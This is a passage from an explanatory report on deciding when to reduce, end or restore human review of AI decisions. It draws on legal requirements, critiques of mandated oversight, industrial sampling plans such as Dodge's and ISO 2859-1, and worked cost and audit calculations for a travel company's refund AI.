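This approach focuses on results, but the guidance sets no enforceable standards, so it is not a binding alternative to human review. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is intended mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, for which banks must work out suitable controls themselves. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to request information about how banks use these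 systems.

A US lender that removes its loan officers must still be able to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A lender that operates in both the US and the EU could use the same credit model without routine human review in the US but need an Article 22 exception, with human intervention on request, in the EU.

### Does mandated review give false assurance?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that legal requirements for human review can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and that the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision when something goes wrong. Walter similarly warns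 in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

Low catch rates in several of the experiments described earlier support Green's premise, but review doesn't always fail. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County resisted some of the wrong scores a fault had produced. The case against a blanket rule is stronger, because a law that requires a reviewer but no evidence of a catch rate treats good and useless checkpoints alike.

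Green proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case to public review. If it can't show this, it may have to do without the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone, and an organisation that cites him only to justify removing its reviewers leaves out these requirements.

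Defenders of human review reply that it also protects accountability and the right to contest a decision. The person affected can try to persuade an official who has the power to change the outcome, and the official can be asked to justify it. This is a good reason to keep a human available, but a weaker reason to have one routinely approve decisions, because an employee who clicks through 1,000 refusals doesn't hear from the people refused.

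Someone who handles challenges has more information, because the applicant can point out a mistake or supply missing facts. The ICO's older guidance tells organisations to expect that many challenges could succeed, partly because an applicant's circumstances may differ from those in the AI's training data.

Suppose a lender's AI refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A routine reviewer who catches 20% of the errors reads all 1,000 files and corrects 20 decisions. If 30 of the wrongly refused applicants challenge the decision instead, and a reviewer corrects 80% of those cases, 24 decisions are corrected. Even if 90 of the correctly refused applicants also challenge theirs, the lender has only 120 cases to review.

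The comparison reverses if few people complain. If only ten of the wrongly refused applicants challenge the decision, the same reviewer corrects eight errors, fewer than even the poor routine review. People may not know that a machine decided their case, or may lack the time or confidence to object. A lender that relies on challenges should therefore check a random sample of uncontested refusals.

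## Decision rules for reducing, ending and restoring review

An organisation that is legally allowed to remove its reviewers still needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough. Much of the advice for businesses sets a threshold for the approval rate. Since the 1940s, factories have used rules that automatically reduce, restore or increase inspection as results come in, but these rules work only if the inspector notices errors.

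### The 95% rule of thumb

Board of Innovation's rule is to end routine review at 95% approval, and its main example is an AI agent that updates customer records and drafts follow-up messages after a sales call. The consultancy says approval rates for such tasks were above 95% in every sales organisation it has worked with, and concludes that the reviewer only adds delay. In *The Checkpoint That Approves Everything*, TinyFish, which sells AI agents, also takes approval above 95% as a sign that reviewers approve nearly everything with little scrutiny.

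At 95% approval, reviewers still change one result in 20. Suppose four out of five of those changes are correct, each review costs $2, and a wrong override costs $10. For every 100 cases, the company pays $210 to prevent four errors, so review pays for itself if a missed error costs more than $52.50 on average. A misspelt name in a customer record costs less than that, while a payment to the wrong supplier may cost far more, so review may be worth keeping for payments but not for customer names, even if both have a 95% approval rate.

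Besides its exception for serious mistakes, Board of Innovation suggests giving every checkpoint an end date from the start. An end date is useful if it makes the company examine the evidence, but removing the reviewer automatically on that date would be a mistake.

The market research firm IDC sets stricter conditions in *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026). Under these conditions, a company can reduce review of supplier risk ratings when reviewers and the AI agree in at least 98% of a statistically significant number of cases, with no high-severity overrides. The AI may then take over only the exact activity it was tested on, and people must be able to take back control at any time.

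Those limits on scope are sensible, but a reviewer who approves everything without reading would produce 100% agreement and no high-severity overrides. IDC also calls a sustained fall in overrides "the strongest available evidence" for automation, but overrides also fall when reviewers become less careful. In its example, an AI reports that staff changed only 15 of 1,240 invoice decisions, all for small amounts. If the staff caught one error in five, the AI made about 75 errors and 60 went through, some possibly for large amounts.

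The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends setting thresholds before deployment, such as an error rate below 0.5% on actions that change data and an override rate below 3%. Setting them early gives the same protection as fixing a trial's margin in advance. Including the error rate is better than using overrides alone, provided that someone establishes the correct answers independently.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

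In 1943, Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published a plan for inspecting production lines. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains, the inspector starts by checking every item. After *i* items in a row without a defect, the inspector checks only a fraction *f* of the items that follow. When the inspector finds a defect, he or she goes back to checking every item.

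The method is also used outside factories. Decrouez and Robinson report in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans* that Australia's agriculture department uses such plans for low-risk arrivals at the border, and that others have used them to audit data entry and online transactions. For an AI system, each decision is an item and the reviewer is the inspector.

Suppose each decision has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and the inspector corrects every error in the decisions checked. Over a long run:

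**Share inspected = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ)**

**Errors that pass, as a share of all decisions = p × (1 − share inspected)**

With *i* = 250, *f* = 10% and an error rate of 1%, full inspection lasts about 1,134 decisions on average, because 250 correct decisions in a row are uncommon at that error rate. Sampling then lasts about 1,000 decisions on average, of which the inspector checks about 100. Over both phases, the inspector checks about 1,234 of every 2,134 decisions, or 58%. Unchecked errors make up about 0.42% of all decisions.

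If 1% of decisions are wrong, an inspector who catches only one error in five sees an error rate of 0.2%. Full inspection then ends after about 325 decisions on average, and the sampling that follows lasts about 5,000. The inspector checks only about 15% of all decisions and misses most of the errors among them, so 0.97% of decisions are still wrong under this plan.

| AI's error rate | Perfect inspector: share checked | Perfect inspector: errors that pass | Catches one in five: share checked | Catches one in five: errors that pass |
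|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.09% | 10% | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 0.36% | 12% | 0.49% |
| 1% | 58% | 0.42% | 15% | 0.97% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.11% | 23% | 1.9% |
| 5% | Almost 100% | Almost none | 58% | 4.4% |

With a perfect inspector, the share of errors that pass never exceeds about 0.44%, however bad the AI is, because more errors lead to more inspection. This limit is the main attraction of Dodge's plan. It does not hold with the weaker inspector, and carelessness even reduces the inspector's workload. An organisation should therefore measure the inspector's catch rate before it adopts the plan.

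Decrouez and Robinson also assume perfect inspection. They admit that this is unlikely in practice but believe their conclusions about how to estimate the error rate from inspection records would still hold. The limit on passing errors, however, does not hold when inspection is poor, as the table shows.

Wrong overrides can keep more decisions under review than necessary. If a reviewer catches every error but also rejects 1% of correct decisions, and each rejection counts as a defect, the plan will keep about 94% of decisions under review. Someone should therefore confirm that an override was correct before it triggers full inspection.

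The formulas also assume a stable process, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines as one where every item has the same probability of a defect, independent of the other items. AI errors may come in bursts, for example when a supplier changes its invoice format. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proves that the plan still limits the error rate without this assumption, but the limit is higher. In the worst case, the AI is always right during full inspection and always wrong during sampling. An average of nine errors then pass before the inspector checks one, so they make up nine of every 260 decisions, or about 3.5%, which is eight times the limit for a stable process.

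The long-run figures are a poor guide for small workloads. *A Study of the Effect of Length of Production Line* (Mayureesawan, 2014) found in simulations that the formulas worked well for runs of at least 2,000 items, but the plans required at most 30 clean items in a row. A plan that requires 250 needs a longer run for the formulas to work well. Under that plan, a department that makes 200 decisions a month with a 1% error rate would wait nearly six months on average before its first reduction in review.

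Even if inspectors make no mistakes, dividing the number of errors found by the number of decisions inspected gives a biased estimate of the error rate at the end of an inspection cycle, because the inspection results determine when the cycle ends. Decrouez and Robinson show this and provide a correction. A separate random sample of fixed size avoids the bias.

Early critics of Dodge's plan objected that a single isolated defect brings back full inspection. In a later version, CSP-2, the inspector keeps sampling after a defect and restores full inspection only if another appears among the next *k* inspected items. In CSP-3, the inspector also checks every one of the next few items after a defect before returning to sampling. CSP-3 suits AI systems well, since a software fault often affects several cases close together.

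### The switching rules of ISO 2859-1

Factories often check a sample from each batch of goods to decide whether to accept the whole batch. The main international standard for this is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026). ISO says the standard can also apply to maintenance records and administrative procedures, so an organisation could treat a day's AI decisions as a batch.

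SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts when inspectors should change the level of inspection:

| Current inspection | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened inspection |
| Tightened | Five consecutive batches pass | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | Five batches fail | Discontinue inspection |
| Normal | A score based on recent batches reaches 30 | Reduced inspection |
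| Reduced | One batch fails | Normal inspection |

A process needs a sustained good record to qualify for reduced inspection, but a single failed batch returns it to normal inspection. The same approach makes sense for AI because a few unnecessary reviews usually do less harm than an unnoticed fault. Board of Innovation recommends revisiting controls every quarter, but a fault could affect thousands of cases in that time.

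Discontinuing inspection means that samples are no longer an adequate basis for accepting batches until the producer improves the process, not that every batch is accepted. In the equivalent case, an organisation would have to suspend its AI system or have people check every decision.

The 2026 edition also introduced skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors accept some batches without checking them. According to ISO's final draft, after ten consecutive batches meet the criteria, inspectors may check only two in five batches, chosen at random. The producer must also have satisfactory quality controls. The standard applies separately to each production process, and an organisation should likewise treat a new version of its AI as a new process.

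### Ending review for some cases

An organisation doesn't have to choose between reviewing every case and reviewing none. The formula for the value of the checkpoint can show which cases are worth reviewing. Review is worthwhile if the AI's probability of error in a case is above this threshold:

**Threshold = (R + w × W) / (c × M + w × W)**

As before, *R* is the cost of a review, *c* the catch rate, *M* the harm of a missed error, *w* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and *W* the harm of a wrong override. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a wrong override does 10 units of harm, and the reviewer overrides 1% of correct recommendations.

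| Harm of a missed error | Threshold if the reviewer catches 80% | Threshold if the reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.6% | 52% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 0.55% |

The threshold for serious errors is roughly 100 times lower than for minor ones, so a single confidence cutoff for all cases makes little sense. The table also shows that weak reviewers should see fewer cases than strong ones, because each of their reviews prevents less harm. Where the remaining harm is too high, the organisation should improve the reviews or stop using the AI for those cases.

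A confidence threshold applies this by sending a case to a person when the AI's confidence score is too low. The score must be calibrated, meaning the AI is right in about 99% of the cases where its score is 99%. If it is right in only 96% of them, unreviewed errors will be four times as common as expected. The organisation should check calibration separately for each type of case, using a random sample with known answers. In Texas's school tests, confidence scores helped identify the answers that needed human scorers.

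A confidence score doesn't show whether the reviewer would do better. In a method called learning to defer, developers train the system to predict when a person is likely to make the better decision, not just when the AI is unsure. Suppose an insurer finds these error rates on difficult claims:

| Type of claim | AI's errors | Reviewer's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten receipts | 10% | 2% |
| Foreign medical bills | 20% | 25% |

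A confidence threshold would probably send both types to the reviewer. A well-trained deferral rule would send only the receipts, because the reviewer would make the decisions on foreign bills worse. The AI still gets one in five foreign bills wrong, so the insurer needs a specialist for them.

To train such a rule, developers need cases with both a reviewer's independent decision and the correct answer, so blind comparisons are especially useful. The rule also depends on the reviewers whose decisions it was trained on. If experienced reviewers leave, or the remaining ones become overloaded with difficult cases, the system may keep sending cases to people who no longer handle them better than the AI.

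Simple rules based on case type and severity are easier to explain and audit than a learned rule. A company might end review of refunds under $100 when its own records show that it cancelled the trip, but still review all refunds over $2,000. ISO's final draft similarly sets a much lower acceptance limit for the most serious faults than for minor ones.

For AI agents, AWS advises limiting any standing approval to a specific command, resource or set of parameters. Riskier operations should require either approval every time or periodic reconfirmation. Permission to delete any file is much broader than permission to delete files in one temporary folder, even if a person has approved the last 500 deletions. AWS warns that approving all future actions of one type effectively removes human oversight of them.

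### A defensible order of steps

This sequence combines the methods described so far and hasn't been tested as a whole. It assumes that the law permits reducing or ending review and that reviewers are there to correct errors. The example is the travel company whose reviewers agreed with its AI on 99% of refund requests for cancelled trips.

1. Fix the tolerated harm. The company decides that it will accept at most five wrong decisions per 1,000 and will keep reviewing refunds above $2,000. It writes down how it will count errors and who can stop the change.

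2. Measure blind agreement and find the correct answers. Staff decide 1,200 requests without seeing the AI's answers, and the company checks every case against its booking records. The AI is wrong once and the staff 12 times. The 95% upper bound on the AI's error rate is about 0.4%, which is within the limit.

3. Measure the catch rate. The company places 50 of the AI's known mistakes among real cases, and reviewers catch 20 of them, or 40%. In 10,000 ordinary cases, the AI would make about eight errors, of which reviewers would catch about three. The log shows 100 overrides per 10,000 cases, so about 97 of them would be wrong. Even if the AI made 40 errors, the most that the upper bound allows, reviewers would catch 16 and make 84 wrong overrides. A missed error would have to be more than five times as harmful as a wrong override for review to reduce harm, even before counting its cost.

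4. Check outcomes. For three months, a random half of the requests skip review, and the company compares complaints, disputed payments and refunds that it later reverses. This trial is too small to detect a modest increase in a rare harm. But it could reveal a fault that occurs only when the AI acts alone, such as sending the same refund twice.

5. Remove review by case type. The company starts with cancelled trips below the $2,000 limit, since it has tested those, and keeps reviewers for duplicate bookings and illness. It can widen the change in stages, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals, but each new type of case needs its own evidence.

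6. Keep a random audit. Auditors decide a random 5% of the unreviewed requests without seeing the AI's answers, then compare the results.

If an early step fails, the company can stop before it puts customers at risk. An AI with a 2% error rate would probably fail the second step. If the reviewers caught 95% of seeded errors and made few wrong overrides, the third step might show that review is worth keeping even though the AI met the company's limit.

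The size of the audit determines how many errors are likely to pass before an auditor catches one:

**Average errors that pass first = 1 / (share audited × catch rate) − 1**

If auditors check a random 5% of cases and catch 90% of the errors in them, an average of about 21 errors will pass before they catch one. If they see the AI's answers and catch only 40%, the average rises to 49. These averages don't depend on how often the AI errs, although a worse AI reaches them sooner. A 5% audit is reasonable for small refunds that the company can correct later, but not for decisions where each error could seriously injure someone.

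### When to restore review

The company should choose its triggers for restoring review before it removes any reviewers. Otherwise, managers who have already counted the savings will decide whether a problem is serious enough to bring reviewers back.

A new model version is the clearest trigger for restoring review, because the existing evidence came from the old version. Changes to the instructions, confidence threshold or connected software can matter just as much. The organisation can run the new version in shadow mode while the old one stays in use, then switch once the new one has passed the same tests. If the supplier changes the model without notice or withdraws the old version, human review should return until the tests are complete.

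Changes in the inputs can give an early warning because the travel company can detect them without knowing the correct decisions. It could monitor the share of requests in each language, the number of missing fields, and the mix of case types. If an airline failure doubles the number of cancellations, or a new form omits the booking date, the company should restore review for the affected cases. Not every change causes errors, so the company can end this review quickly if a fresh sample shows that the AI still performs well.

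Audit failures need a numerical trigger. Restoring full review after any single error, as in Dodge's plan, would cause frequent false alarms in a large audit. This table shows the probability of reaching two possible triggers in 500 audited decisions if the auditors find every error:

| AI's true error rate | At least one error | At least three errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 46% |
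| 1% | 99% | 88% |

Restoring review after three errors in 500 cases is a reasonable rule for the travel company, since it rarely restores review when the AI is working well and usually does so when the error rate reaches 1%. A single severe error should trigger an immediate investigation of similar cases. The company should also test its auditors, because if they catch only half of the errors, an AI with a 1% error rate will reach the three-error trigger only 46% of the time.

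Complaints can reveal harms that auditors don't recognise, but they arrive late and rarely come from customers who wrongly received a refund. The company should therefore treat a rise in complaints as a reason to restore review, but shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as proof that the AI is working.

Restoring review also takes people. If the company handles 6,500 cancelled-trip requests a month and each takes three minutes to review, it needs 325 hours of work a month, or more than two full-time employees. It must be able to reassign trained staff or slow the AI down until it finds enough reviewers. According to Board of Innovation, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced 45 call-centre roles with AI voice bots, then began rehiring staff within days as unresolved customer problems mounted. Those employees answered calls rather than reviewing decisions, but a company that ends review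 could also find that it needs staff back at short notice.

### What is lost when review ends

Ending review also ends the supply of disagreements between people and the AI, which can reveal unclear policies and provide corrections for training the next version. Without new human decisions, the organisation is much less likely to notice if a stable system becomes unstable. This weakens Board of Innovation's argument that once a system is stable, the review that used to improve it becomes "pure drag".

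A random audit replaces part of this information. It produces far fewer decisions than full review, but each blind decision is better evidence than an ordinary approval. It also includes few rare cases. If the travel company later ended review for illness requests, which make up about 500 of every 10,000 cases, a 5% audit would cover only about 25 of them. The company should audit a larger share of rare or serious cases, then weight the results so that they don't distort the overall error rate.

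Reviewers may also lose skill, which is a problem for any organisation that plans to bring them back. People who haven't decided a refund for a year may not know the current policy or recognise a new kind of fraud. Board of Innovation, a consultancy, reports that Toyota keeps automation below 8% on certain key processes so that its workers retain the expertise to respond when something goes wrong, but this example doesn't measure how quickly skills decline.

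Blind audits help here too, since auditors must make the whole decision themselves. The company could rotate this work among staff who would return to full review in an emergency, and include difficult cases as well as routine ones. If five former reviewers split 325 audits a month equally, each makes 65 independent decisions. The company can then use seeded errors to test whether they still catch the AI's mistakes, which is a better test of readiness than years of experience.
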